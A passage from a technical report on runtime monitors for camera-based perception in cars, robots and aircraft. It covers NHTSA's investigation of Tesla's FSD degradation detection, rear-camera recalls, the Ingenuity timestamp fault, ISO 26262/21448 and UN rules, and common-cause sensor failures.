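When alarms come in groups, the monitor has to wait for 24 alarms in a row before reacting to keep false reactions below one an hour. A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 23 metres in the added time.

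The delay is longer if the monitor misses some bad frames. If it recognizes each bad frame independently with 80% probability, three alarms in a row take 5 frames on average. If the probability is only 20%, as it might be with mild damage, the average is 155 frames, or about 5 seconds. Requiring three alarms within any ten frames would be much faster in that case, but would cause somewhat more false reactions.

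For robots that carry out tasks, false alarms need to be measured over a whole attempt. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) studies monitors for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, and defines the false-alarm rate as the share of successful attempts in which the monitor raises an alarm at any point. If false alarms occurred independently on 0.1% of frames, a one-minute task at 30 frames a second would have an 83% chance of at least one. The paper also rates monitors on how early they raise an alarm, since an alarm is of little use after the robot has, for example, dropped a cup.

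### Consistency between sensors and over time

A monitor can compare a camera with other sensors. If a lidar detects a large object 15 metres ahead and the camera's detector reports an empty road, one of them is wrong. Comparing two sensors does not show which, but adding a third, such as a radar, can. If the lidar and radar readings match and the camera's differs, the fault is probably in the camera. The comparison fails if all the sensors being compared have the same blind spot, as when dense fog hides the object from both a camera and a lidar.

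Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, extend this reasoning to a complete perception system. Their diagnostic graph records the parts of the system and the tests that relate them. The monitor uses fixed rules, probabilities or a trained model to infer which part is faulty from the pattern of failed tests. They recreated several realistic failures in a driving simulator with Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Their monitors outperformed simpler ones, added very little computing time and could have prevented some accidents. These results come from simulation, with failures that the researchers chose themselves.

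Monitors can also compare sensor data over time. If a camera and a lidar give conflicting data about an obstacle, and the camera's obstacle jumps by 5 metres between two frames while the lidar's moves smoothly, the camera is more likely to be faulty. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) found in theory, with a localization system as its case study, that such checks over time can make faults easier to identify. Kaakai and Raffi propose combining monitors that cover the present, the recent past and the near future, each applied to a network's input, internal values and output.

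### Black frames, frozen frames and mild noise

A black frame is the easiest of the three to detect by day. At night and in tunnels, the monitor can use the vehicle's headlights to tell a failed camera from a dark scene, because a working camera should at least record the road they light.

A monitor that checks images one at a time cannot detect a frozen frame. A frame counter can reveal it, as can a comparison with the vehicle's movement. For example, if a vehicle drives at 50 kilometres an hour and its camera delivers ten frames a second, the vehicle moves 1.4 metres between frames. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a parked car 1.8 metres wide and 20 metres ahead should grow from 90 to about 97 pixels wide in the image. If nothing in the image has changed, the image is old. This comparison does not work while the vehicle is standing still, so a camera that freezes at a red light may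 go unnoticed until the vehicle moves off.

Mild noise is the hardest to catch without many false alarms. *TERMon* (2026) tested a detector on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small, artificially damaged photographs. The detector uses eight features of a network's behaviour. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it flagged 76.2% of the images with the most severe contrast damage, but far fewer with most other kinds. Using just one of the features raised the contrast figure to 82.4%. The detector did not reliably catch noise, blur or compression, because they spread small changes over many features. Some clean images are also difficult for the network and produce the same signs of uncertainty as damaged ones.

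In the runway experiment, the input monitor did detect the mildest noise, but it used a reference that probably contained almost no noise, so the two results don't contradict each other. A monitor can measure noise quite well if it has an expected level to compare against, for example one based on the exposure and gain settings. Measuring the noise doesn't show whether it will cause a wrong answer, and failing to detect it often does no harm.

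### Monitors for the whole system

How dangerous an error is depends on the situation. A 1-metre error in an aircraft's estimate of its position matters little in the middle of a taxiway but a great deal at the edge. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) therefore trains a monitor on failures of the whole system. It first uses reachability analysis to calculate the situations from which a controller will end up in an unsafe state, then trains a classifier on camera images from those situations. When the classifier flags a similar image during operation, a fallback controller takes over.

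In tests on a system that taxis an aircraft by camera, this monitor worked better than one that looked for errors in the network's predictions and one based on disagreement between several networks. It can ignore a bad image that does not endanger the aircraft, which should reduce unnecessary interventions. But its training examples come from tests made in advance, so it could still miss kinds of camera fault that those tests did not include.

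A monitor also has to be retested whenever the system it protects changes. *Impact of machine learning on safety monitors* simulated a vehicle with a learning controller and a separate safety monitor, and found that improving the controller could make the monitor less effective. Suppose the controller at first gets into 100 dangerous situations and the monitor resolves 90 of them, leaving 10 accidents. Further training reduces the dangerous situations to 20, but mostly removes those the monitor would have caught. Accidents then fall only from 10 to 8 if the monitor resolves 12 of the remaining 20, and rise to 12 if it resolves 8.

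## Sensor failures in vehicles and aircraft in service

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, is investigating whether a runtime monitor in Tesla's cars works. The monitor, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, should detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and warn the driver early enough to take over. It is part of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes using only cameras while the driver supervises.

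### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024 because of four Tesla crashes. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), each car had driven into sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions with FSD on. A 2021 Model Y killed a pedestrian. The other three cars were Model 3s, and one of those crashes reportedly caused an injury, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. NHTSA learned of all four through its Standing General Order, which requires manufacturers to report certain crashes that involve driver assistance or automated driving.

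On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, this is the last step before the agency closes a case or presses for a recall, and it typically takes up to 18 months. NHTSA has not made a finding of defect in this case.

| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Preliminary evaluation | Engineering analysis |
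| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Injuries | 1 | 1 |
| Vehicles covered (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Alleged problem | Failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility | Failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately |

The number of vehicles rose at least partly because the second estimate includes cars from the 2025 and 2026 model years. That estimate counts cars equipped with FSD, whether or not they have shown a fault.

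The March 2026 wording also made the alleged defect more specific. A car that loses sight of the road in fog has the defect only if it fails to warn the driver in time, regardless of whether the driver notices the fog and brakes.

The warning must give the driver enough time to stop. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres a second, the driver needs 2 seconds to react, and the car then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It covers 60 metres before braking and 64 metres while braking, so the warning has to come at least 124 metres, or about 4 seconds at that speed, before a stationary obstacle. If the cameras cannot make out a car more than 60 metres away, a warning triggered by that car comes too late. The monitor therefore has to react to the fog itself, before an obstacle is visible.

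*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the closing summary of an NHTSA evaluation, reports that in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras and/or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The summary does not count these two failures separately, although they call for different remedies. A monitor that misses glare altogether needs better detection, while one that detects it late may need only a lower threshold.

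Tesla's replies revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. NHTSA writes that in each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Electrek applies this statement to all the investigated crashes, but in NHTSA's text it directly follows the mention of the additional ones. It is also unlikely to describe the crash that killed a pedestrian, unless there was a vehicle ahead as well.

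### Tesla's update and the missing reports

Tesla introduced the degradation detection system after it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024. Tesla began developing an update to the system the next day. NHTSA says its findings include updates made in response to known crashes, though the dates alone don't prove that the report prompted this update.

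Tesla analysed the nine crashes and told NHTSA that the update may have affected three of them if it had been installed at the time. That doesn't mean it would have prevented three, because an earlier warning can affect a crash even if the driver still cannot stop. Tesla made the estimate itself, from data that outsiders don't have, but a manufacturer has little reason to understate the benefit of its own update. The update therefore probably would have made no difference in most of the crashes.

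NHTSA opened the engineering analysis in March 2026 with its second document titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, which extends the agency's concern to the updated system and lists six more recent incidents to analyse. The agency did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, so it could not compare crashes before and after the update.

The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD switched on. NHTSA believes that this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period, and crashes that Tesla's software never labelled may never be counted. Late reports add to the uncertainty, though they can still enter the count eventually. In a separate audit, NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025)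 that it had found numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier.

### What NHTSA asked in July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, contains 24 requests. In several, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognize fog or glare once it comes into view, how much later it alerts the driver, and how long after the alert it switches itself off. Those intervals would allow a direct check of a calculation like the 4-second one above. NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognize.

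NHTSA also asks about "direct photon counting", which Tesla said in an April 2025 earnings call eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. The agency requests a technical description, the test results, and the hardware and software versions that use it. For each crash, Tesla must also assess whether photon counting would have improved detection, or explain why it cannot tell. The answers could show how much of the claimed improvement comes from the cameras and how much from software. They would not settle the matter for fog or dust, which hide objects differently from glare.

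During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". The agency's letter describes it as particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system in the nine crashes, and asks for the related messages, technical reports and test records. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting situations that cameras miss. This is a guess from the title, since Electrek concedes that it does not know the contents. NHTSA has read the document, so its interest is stronger evidence than the title, but the letter reports no findings from it.

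NHTSA also asks why, in 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Drivers notice a silent alert only if they are looking at the screen, and NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known they needed to intervene. Tesla may have had a good reason for the change, since drivers learn to ignore a warning that sounds too often. The agency wants the studies behind the decision, which should show whether Tesla tested how quickly drivers respond to the new version.

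NHTSA's request about false positives involves the same conflict. If the monitor mistakes harmless glare for a serious loss of vision, the car may brake or slow down for no reason. The agency asks Tesla for every change it has made since April 2023 to reduce such events, and for any trade-offs it observed.

To see why the trade-off matters, suppose a monitor gives each stretch of road a score from 0 to 1 for how badly glare impairs the cameras. A test contains 1,000 harmless stretches and 50 dangerous ones:

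| Alarm threshold | False alarms | Dangerous stretches missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 200 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 15 |

In this invented example, the higher threshold removes 80% of the false alarms but triples the number of missed dangers. Customers would notice the drop in false alarms every day but hardly ever notice the missed dangers. NHTSA therefore asks for the numbers of true and false positives and negatives for each such change, and for two versions of the monitor that Tesla calls "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". Engineers could use the real counts to tell whether an update improved the monitor or only made it give fewer warnings.

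The letter also quotes 15 public statements and asks whether each matches what the system can do. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes these statements has less reason to take over in fog, so they are relevant to the warning as well as to marketing.

### Tesla's position

Tesla says, including in a website footnote that NHTSA quotes in the letter, that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. On this view, a driver who can see fog through the windscreen should respond to it without waiting for an alert. But the driver does not see the camera image, and low sun from the side may cause flare in a camera while barely affecting the driver's own view.

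Low sun can also weaken driver monitoring. Tesla uses a cabin camera to monitor the driver's eyes, but the owner's manual says this monitoring does not activate if sunglasses hide them, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). Glare that impairs the outside cameras also gives drivers a good reason to wear sunglasses, so it may weaken both safeguards at the same time.

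Musk has defended the removal of radar by arguing that it made the combined data worse. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a post in which he wrote that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio. In private messages to Electrek, he accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed at the time.

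Tesla's broader defence is its accident record. According to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), cars using FSD in North America travelled 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions, which Tesla defines as collisions that deploy an airbag. Tesla puts the US average at about 699,000 miles. Teslas driven by hand with active safety features travelled about 2.1 million miles between major collisions, so Teslas using FSD went 2.4 to 2.7 times as far, rather than the seven times that Tesla often cites.

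### After the August deadline

NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to answer 24 information requests. A week before the deadline, Tesla asked for six more weeks to answer eight of them, and NHTSA agreed the next day (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). Those eight, which became due on 23 September, included the questions on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", false positives and the details of each crash. The answers on mileage, public statements and the softened alert were still due in August.

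The case was still an engineering analysis in October, according to Digital Trends, whose timeline lists no resulting recall. Tesla's answers may also remain confidential. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that Tesla had requested confidentiality for an entire earlier reply, so no public version was available. The law allows companies to protect business secrets this way, but outsiders must then rely on NHTSA's summaries and Tesla's own statistics.

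### What the crash numbers leave out

Judging how safe FSD is in poor visibility would require the number of crashes in glare, fog and dust, the number of miles FSD drove in those conditions, and the same figures for human drivers. Neither the count of nine crashes nor the figure of 5 million miles between collisions is enough.

Suppose a fleet drives 1 billion miles with driver assistance and has 200 major collisions, or one per 5 million miles. If 10 of those collisions happened during 10 million miles of fog and glare, the rate in those conditions is one per million miles, five times the overall rate. The overall rate would look excellent whether the system was safer or more dangerous than human drivers in fog and glare. The system halves the risk if human drivers have a collision every 500,000 miles in those conditions, but doubles it if they have one every 2 million miles.

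NHTSA asks Tesla for the miles driven each month in each mode, including FSD and manual driving. These figures would fill part of the gap, but they would not separate clear days from fog, and they would start in July 2024, after the fatal crash. Drivers also choose when to use FSD. If cautious drivers switch it off when fog appears, the remaining FSD miles in fog come disproportionately from the drivers who trust it most.

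Tesla's definition of a major collision can leave out pedestrian collisions, the accidents that matter most here, because they often do not set off the airbags. NHTSA's much wider definition includes any impact that causes property damage, injury or death in poor visibility if FSD was on at any time from 15 seconds before the crash. A car moving at 30 metres a second covers 450 metres in that time, so the count can include crashes in which the driver had already taken over. This is reasonable for an investigation, because a system that hands over control too late may have caused the crash, but it means the two sets of numbers cannot be combined into a rate.

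Raw crash counts are also a poor way to compare manufacturers. Tesla accounts for most US crash reports involving this level of driver assistance, but Teslarati points out that Tesla's cars also drive far more miles with such systems than its rivals' cars do.

Even a detailed crash report may not show whether a sensor failed. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said that he was asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) switched on. Digital Trends noted that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active at impact or established that the cameras' view was impaired. Flashing lights might have interfered with the cameras, or the software might have detected the patrol car and planned the wrong path. The recorded images and the detector's output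 could show which of these happened, but the manufacturer holds them.

Public records can also be too heavily redacted to help. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe three more deaths in crashes where federal records list Autopilot or FSD as engaged, and question how much the public can learn from the redacted records. These crashes do not count as camera failures unless someone establishes that poor camera vision contributed to them.

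California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report their mileage and the occasions when the software gave up control or a test driver took over. These disengagement reports are hard to use for counting sensor faults because companies describe the causes in their own words. One company might write "camera fault" where another writes "perception discrepancy", which could equally describe a dirty lens, a late frame or a network that mistook a shadow for a kerb. The count would depend heavily on how the analyst sorts these phrases. Test drivers also take over at different levels of risk, so a cautious company can report more disengagements than a careless one with worse sensors.

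### Cameras that go blank or freeze

Recalls give a clearer view of internal faults, at least for rear-view cameras. US rules require new cars to show the driver an image when reversing, so a camera that goes blank or freezes can put a car in breach of a safety standard even if it has never caused an accident. Three large US recalls had different causes:

- In December 2021 Tesla recalled about 356,000 Model 3 cars because opening and closing the boot could wear out the cable that carries the camera's image.
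- In January 2025 Tesla recalled about 239,000 cars because a circuit board in the car's computer could short out and leave the screen without an image.
- In May 2025 Ford recalled about 1.1 million vehicles because a software error could delay the image, freeze it or stop it from appearing.

Because none of these faults was in the lens or the image sensor, adding dirt or dead pixels to recorded images would not have revealed them. Testing the data link and the receiving computer might have. The Ford fault is the most worrying of the three for automated driving, because a delayed image can look normal and software, unlike a reversing driver, cannot turn round and look.

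The recall figures include every vehicle that might have the fault, and only a small share may ever develop it. They also cannot be compared directly with the 3.2 million vehicles in the FSD investigation, because the recalls followed an identified fault and investigators have not yet established one in the FSD case.

A software remedy also needs checking after release. In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles to improve the controls against misuse of Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system, although it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. NHTSA opened a new inquiry four months later, partly because of crashes in cars that already had the update. Digital Trends observes that a high completion rate shows only that cars received the remedy. The same would apply to any update of the degradation detection system.

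### One lost image on Mars

In a rare case, engineers traced a sensor-data fault on the Mars helicopter Ingenuity from its origin to its effect on a flight. The helicopter took off for its sixth flight on 22 May 2021 to climb to 10 metres and photograph an area to the west, according to NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*.

Ingenuity estimated its motion using an inertial measurement unit, which sensed acceleration and rotation, and a downward-facing camera. Small errors in the unit's readings build up over time, so the camera took 30 pictures a second to help correct them. Spaceflight Now's *Mars helicopter 'muscles through' navigation glitch on sixth flight* explains that each picture carried a timestamp, and that the software compared successive pictures of rocks and sand ripples to work out how the helicopter had moved.

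About 54 seconds into the sixth flight of the Mars helicopter Ingenuity, one image was lost from the stream, and every image after it arrived with the wrong timestamp. The lost image alone would have mattered little, since the next was due a thirtieth of a second later. But the wrong timestamps made the software keep correcting errors that did not exist, according to an account by Håvard Grip, the helicopter's chief pilot, reprinted in Mars Daily's *Surviving an in flight anomaly*. Fierce Electronics' *Ingenuity Mars copter survives 6th flight glitch, lands safely* reports that the helicopter tilted back and forth by up to 20 degrees.

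A rough calculation shows how a small timing error can have this effect. If the helicopter was moving at 4 metres a second and each timestamp was wrong by one frame, or 33 milliseconds, the software would compare each picture with a position 13 centimetres from the correct one. If the helicopter was also tilting at 40 degrees a second, the angle would be off by 1.3 degrees. The software would treat these differences as drift and adjust its estimates, and the helicopter would then steer to correct a movement it had not made. The new movement changes the error in the next comparison, which can keep the oscillation going.

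The images themselves were sound, so checks of brightness, sharpness or noise would not have flagged any of them. A frame counter could have revealed the gap and let the software restore the correct times.

Ingenuity still landed safely, about 5 metres from its intended spot. NASA credits the generous margin for errors, including timing errors, that engineers had built into the flight controls, and the decision to stop using camera images in the last part of the descent. The oscillation died down once the helicopter stopped using the mistimed images. This worked because the inertial unit could guide the helicopter for the few seconds that remained, whereas a car on a motorway usually can't go without camera images for as long as it would need to.

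Ingenuity most likely crashed on its 72nd and last flight, in January 2024, because the sand below had too few visible features for its navigation software to track, according to NASA JPL's *NASA performs first aircraft accident investigation on another world*. Even a working camera with correct timestamps may therefore not provide enough information to navigate.

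## Redundant sensors and safety standards

Ingenuity landed safely because its engineers had left a margin for errors. A car manufacturer also has to convince others that its margin is large enough, often with a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that breaks the claim "the car is safe enough" into smaller claims, such as "the car stops safely if the front camera goes black", and supports each with analysis and tests.

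### Broken and unbroken systems

The international standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics and assumes that the vehicle would be safe if everything worked as designed. That assumption is doubtful for a system that relies on cameras, so ISO (2022) published ISO 21448 on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, at every level from simple driver assistance to full automation.

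ISO 21448 attributes these hazards to a functional insufficiency and a triggering condition that exposes it. A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a limit of the system's performance. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency-braking system mistakes a road sign for a car and brakes. The insufficiency is inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a car.

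The four cases below show how the division works in practice.

| Case | Main standard | When the other standard applies |
|---|---|---|
| Dead pixel | ISO 26262, because a photosite has failed | The detector misses a car because of one black dot, which shows a lack of robustness |
| Foggy scene | ISO 21448, because the camera works as designed | A faulty chip stops the software that should detect fog |
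| Noisy night image | ISO 21448, because a healthy sensor also has shot noise | A damaged circuit has raised the read noise |
| Dirty lens | ISO 21448, because no electronics have failed | The lens is dirty because the washer's controller has failed |

A dirty lens is the hardest problem to assign to one safety standard. ISO 21448 gives a sensor blocked by ice as an example of a condition that needs a response, but *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the UN Economic Commission for Europe's rules for driver assistance, counts sensor blockage as a "non-electrical" failure. ISO lists weather under both ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, which makes sense because rain can hide a pedestrian or get into a connector and short it out. A manufacturer with separate teams for the two ISO standards has to make sure that one of them is responsible for dirty sensors.

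### Diagnostic coverage

ISO 26262 rates each hazard from A to D according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. D is the most demanding level. For levels B to D, the standard sets numerical targets for random hardware faults, though some of these targets are only recommendations at the lower levels.

| Level | Faults that cannot cause the hazard alone | Hidden faults that must be detectable or harmless | Dangerous failures per billion hours |
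|---|---|---|---|
| B | at least 90% | at least 60% | fewer than 100 |
| C | at least 97% | at least 80% | fewer than 100 |
| D | at least 99% | at least 90% | fewer than 10 |

The second column includes harmless faults and faults that a check catches. The third column concerns faults that do no damage until something else breaks, such as a defect in the check itself.

Diagnostic coverage is the share of potentially dangerous faults that a system's checks catch. Suppose a camera has 1,000 hardware faults per billion hours, and 500 of them are potentially dangerous. Of these, 350 stop the images, 100 freeze them and 50 slowly degrade them. A timeout catches every missing image, a frame counter catches 95% of the frozen ones, and nothing catches the slow degradation. The checks catch 445 of the 500 faults, a coverage of 89%.

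The remaining 55 faults per billion hours would satisfy level B. A fleet of one million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would have about 22 undetected dangerous faults a year. Level D allows fewer than 10 per billion hours, which requires coverage above 98%. Better checks for missing and frozen images could raise coverage only to 90%, so the manufacturer would also have to catch most of the slow degradation.

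This calculation does not include fog or mud, so a camera can meet the hardware targets for level D and still be useless in fog.

For hazards that arise without a fault, a manufacturer sets an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum accident rate derived from traffic statistics, and a validation target for showing that the vehicle meets it. ISO's example of a target is a test run of a certain number of hours without hazardous behaviour. To show with 95% confidence that a car has fewer than one dangerous miss per 100,000 hours of fog, such a run must include about 300,000 hours in fog without one. If fog makes up 1% of driving time, that takes 30 million hours of ordinary driving. Weather chambers and simulators can shorten this, but only to the extent that their fog affects the sensors as real fog does.

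ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both standards to artificial intelligence. Developers who follow it define the range of inputs a model has to handle, show that the training and test data cover that range, and keep checking the model after release. The American standard UL 4600 requires vehicles that drive without human supervision to have a safety case that addresses degraded sensors. It sets no minimum performance level, so two companies can meet it with different sensors and different tolerances for dirt on them.

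### What the UN and EU rules require

UN Regulation No 171 applies to systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. An active system must be able to detect a blocked or misaligned sensor if this affects safety. It only has to "aim to" detect "system boundaries", the conditions beyond which it was not designed to help. A manufacturer that treats fog as a boundary therefore has a looser duty to detect fog than mud on the lens. The manufacturer must document any declared boundary that the system cannot detect and justify why this is safe.

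When the system recognizes that it is approaching a boundary, it must inform the driver with "appropriate lead time", which UNECE does not specify in seconds. The regulation's definition of detection range also accounts for sensor ageing over the vehicle's lifetime, so a range measured with a new camera behind a new windscreen is not enough.

The rules for vehicles without a supervising driver are stricter. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022, since amended) requires a fully automated vehicle to recognize the limits of the conditions it was designed for, including rain, snow, fog and light intensity. The vehicle must also anticipate when it will leave those conditions, diagnose its own faults, and stop safely if it reaches a limit or can no longer drive. The manufacturer must have a process for managing wear, "especially for sensors".

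UNECE's vehicle forum adopted worldwide rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, run a safety management system and monitor their vehicles in service. An earlier draft required a system to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

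One part of the package is a global technical regulation. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, notes that the regulation sets no quantitative performance requirements and prescribes no technology. It therefore neither requires radar nor specifies how far a car must be able to see in fog. The other part, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. Under the United Nations (2026) notification of 30 July, it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries and organizations object. In September 2026, UNECE's experts were still reviewing guidance on how to interpret the rules, according to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, so it is too early to know how much evidence on sensor degradation authorities will demand.

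### Sensors that fail together

A second sensor helps only in situations where it does not fail along with the first. If two sensors each fail to detect one obstacle in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle with a probability of 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. If a share β of each sensor's failures has a common cause, the probability is:

P = β × p + [(1 − β) × p]²

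If each of two sensors fails with probability p = 0.001 and β = 5% of those failures have a common cause, the probability that both fail is about 51 in a million. Common causes contribute 50 of this and independent failures 0.9. Adding a third sensor with the same common causes barely changes the result.

| Share with a common cause | Two sensors, joint misses per million | Three sensors, joint misses per million |
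|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 11 | 10 |
| 5% | 51 | 50 |
| 20% | 201 | 200 |

At 5%, reducing the share of common causes to 1% does far more good than buying a third sensor.

Fog can be the common cause of a large share of two cameras' failures. Suppose one obstacle in 1,000 lies in fog so dense that no camera can detect it, and each camera independently misses one in 1,000 of the others. Out of a million obstacles, one camera would miss about 2,000, while two cameras would both miss the 1,000 in the fog and about one elsewhere. The second camera therefore prevents only about half of the first camera's failures.

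Replacing the second camera with a radar that misses one obstacle in 100 in any weather would reduce the joint misses from 1,001 to about 20, even though the radar misses ten times as many obstacles as a camera does in clear air. The camera and radar would both miss about 10 of the 1,000 obstacles in the fog and 10 of the other 999,000. A lidar would help less than the radar because dense fog affects it too.

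These figures are valid only if the radar's misses are independent of the camera's. But a small pedestrian can be hard for both sensors to detect, and slush can block the camera lens and the radar cover at the same time. The two sensors may also share a power supply, a clock or a computer. Engineers can give each sensor its own power supply, but both will still be exposed to the same weather.

### The dispute over camera-only driving

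Tesla uses only cameras for its driver assistance, while most companies that run driverless taxis also use radar and lidar. Elon Musk has argued that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, which can happen when a system combines sensor readings badly. Suppose a camera measures an obstacle's distance with a typical error of 1 metre and a radar with one of 5 metres. Averaging the two with equal weights gives a typical error of 2.5 metres, much worse than the camera alone. Weighting each reading by the inverse square of its typical error gives 0.98 metres, slightly better than the camera alone.

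Accurate extra data should never make the best possible estimate worse, but the system needs a measure of how accurate the data is. That measure is hard to get for radar because its errors are often not random. Older automotive radars measure height poorly, so a bridge over the road can look like a stationary car.

When sensors disagree, the car also needs a rule for when to brake. With the camera and radar from the fog example, a car that brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle will miss very few, but it will also brake for the false alarms of both. Braking only when both report an obstacle reduces false alarms, but the car then misses about 1.1% of obstacles in clear air, eleven times as many as with the camera alone. Adding radar can therefore make a car safer or more dangerous, depending on the rule. The choice of fusion method also made a large difference in the tests on damaged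 data.

In a post quoted by Jalopnik, Musk also argues that humans drive with eyes and brains, so cameras and neural networks are the only way to a general solution. Human driving does show that vision can be sufficient in most conditions, but not that other sensors are useless. Careful people slow down or stop when they cannot see, and a camera-only car could do the same. It would be unable to make some journeys in fog, but it could still be safe if it reliably detected that its view was impaired. Its safety case therefore depends heavily on its degradation monitor, the component that NHTSA is investigating in Tesla's cars.

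On the other side, Jalopnik is broadly right that fog, glare and dust have little effect on radar, but the fog-chamber tests contradict its claim that the same is true of lidar. The better argument for a mixed set of sensors is that those using light and those using radio waves fail in different conditions. Radar can measure the distance to a car hidden by fog, and a camera can read a traffic light that radar cannot.

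The most useful evidence would come from cars that carry both cameras and radar. Engineers could record their drives and run two versions of the software on the same data, one with radar and one without, each trained and tuned with equal effort. They would count missed obstacles and false alarms for each condition (clear air, fog and glare), then test in a closed loop how the car reacts. The older Teslas whose radar the company switched off by software update could have provided this comparison.

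In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for some of this data. It requested any tests in poor visibility from before and after the 2021 switch to cameras, and the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. These distances would show how much range the cameras lose, but not how often a radar would have made up for the loss.

Even perfect counts of missed obstacles and false brakings would not be enough to determine whether radar reduces harm, which also depends on how likely each is to cause a crash. Suppose that over a million hours, radar prevents 20 missed obstacles that each have a 10% chance of causing a crash, and adds 500 false brakings that each have a 0.1% chance. On average, it would prevent 2 crashes and cause 0.5. With 3,000 false brakings, it would cause 3 crashes, more than it prevents. Neither side has published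 figures that show which example is closer to the truth, and the answer for a 2021 radar may not hold for a modern one with higher resolution.

### Responses to a degraded sensor

The mildest response to a degraded sensor is to remove the cause. NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions the car can correct, and the agency notes that wipers may be enough for ordinary rain, headlights for darkness, and a change in camera exposure for some glare. Washing can briefly blur the image, so a car should ideally clean one camera at a time while another covers the same view.

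If cleaning does not help, the vehicle can slow down until it is able to stop within the distance it can see. For a car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the highest safe speed v in metres per second for a visible distance d in metres follows from:

d = 0.5 × v + v² / 8

If the cameras can detect a stationary car 60 metres away, the limit is 72 kilometres an hour. With a detection range of 30 metres, the limit is 49 kilometres an hour. The formula works only with an accurate estimate of the detection range, which is harder to determine than whether there is fog.

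The vehicle can also restrict what it does. A car with a dirty side camera might continue steering within its lane but stop changing lanes. UN Regulation No 171 allows unaffected features to continue if the display shows the driver what is no longer available. It also requires manufacturers to prevent rapid switching between active and standby modes, which could otherwise happen when a monitored value hovers around its alarm threshold.

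A vehicle can hand over control only if a human is ready to drive. In supervised systems, the driver should already be watching the road. At the next level of automation, the driver may do something else but must take over on request. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, which covers such systems for lane keeping, requires them to be able to stop by themselves if the driver does not respond appropriately, according to a summary on the legal site Lexploria. Except in a severe failure, the driver must have at least ten seconds to respond before the stop begins. At 130 kilometres an hour, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds.

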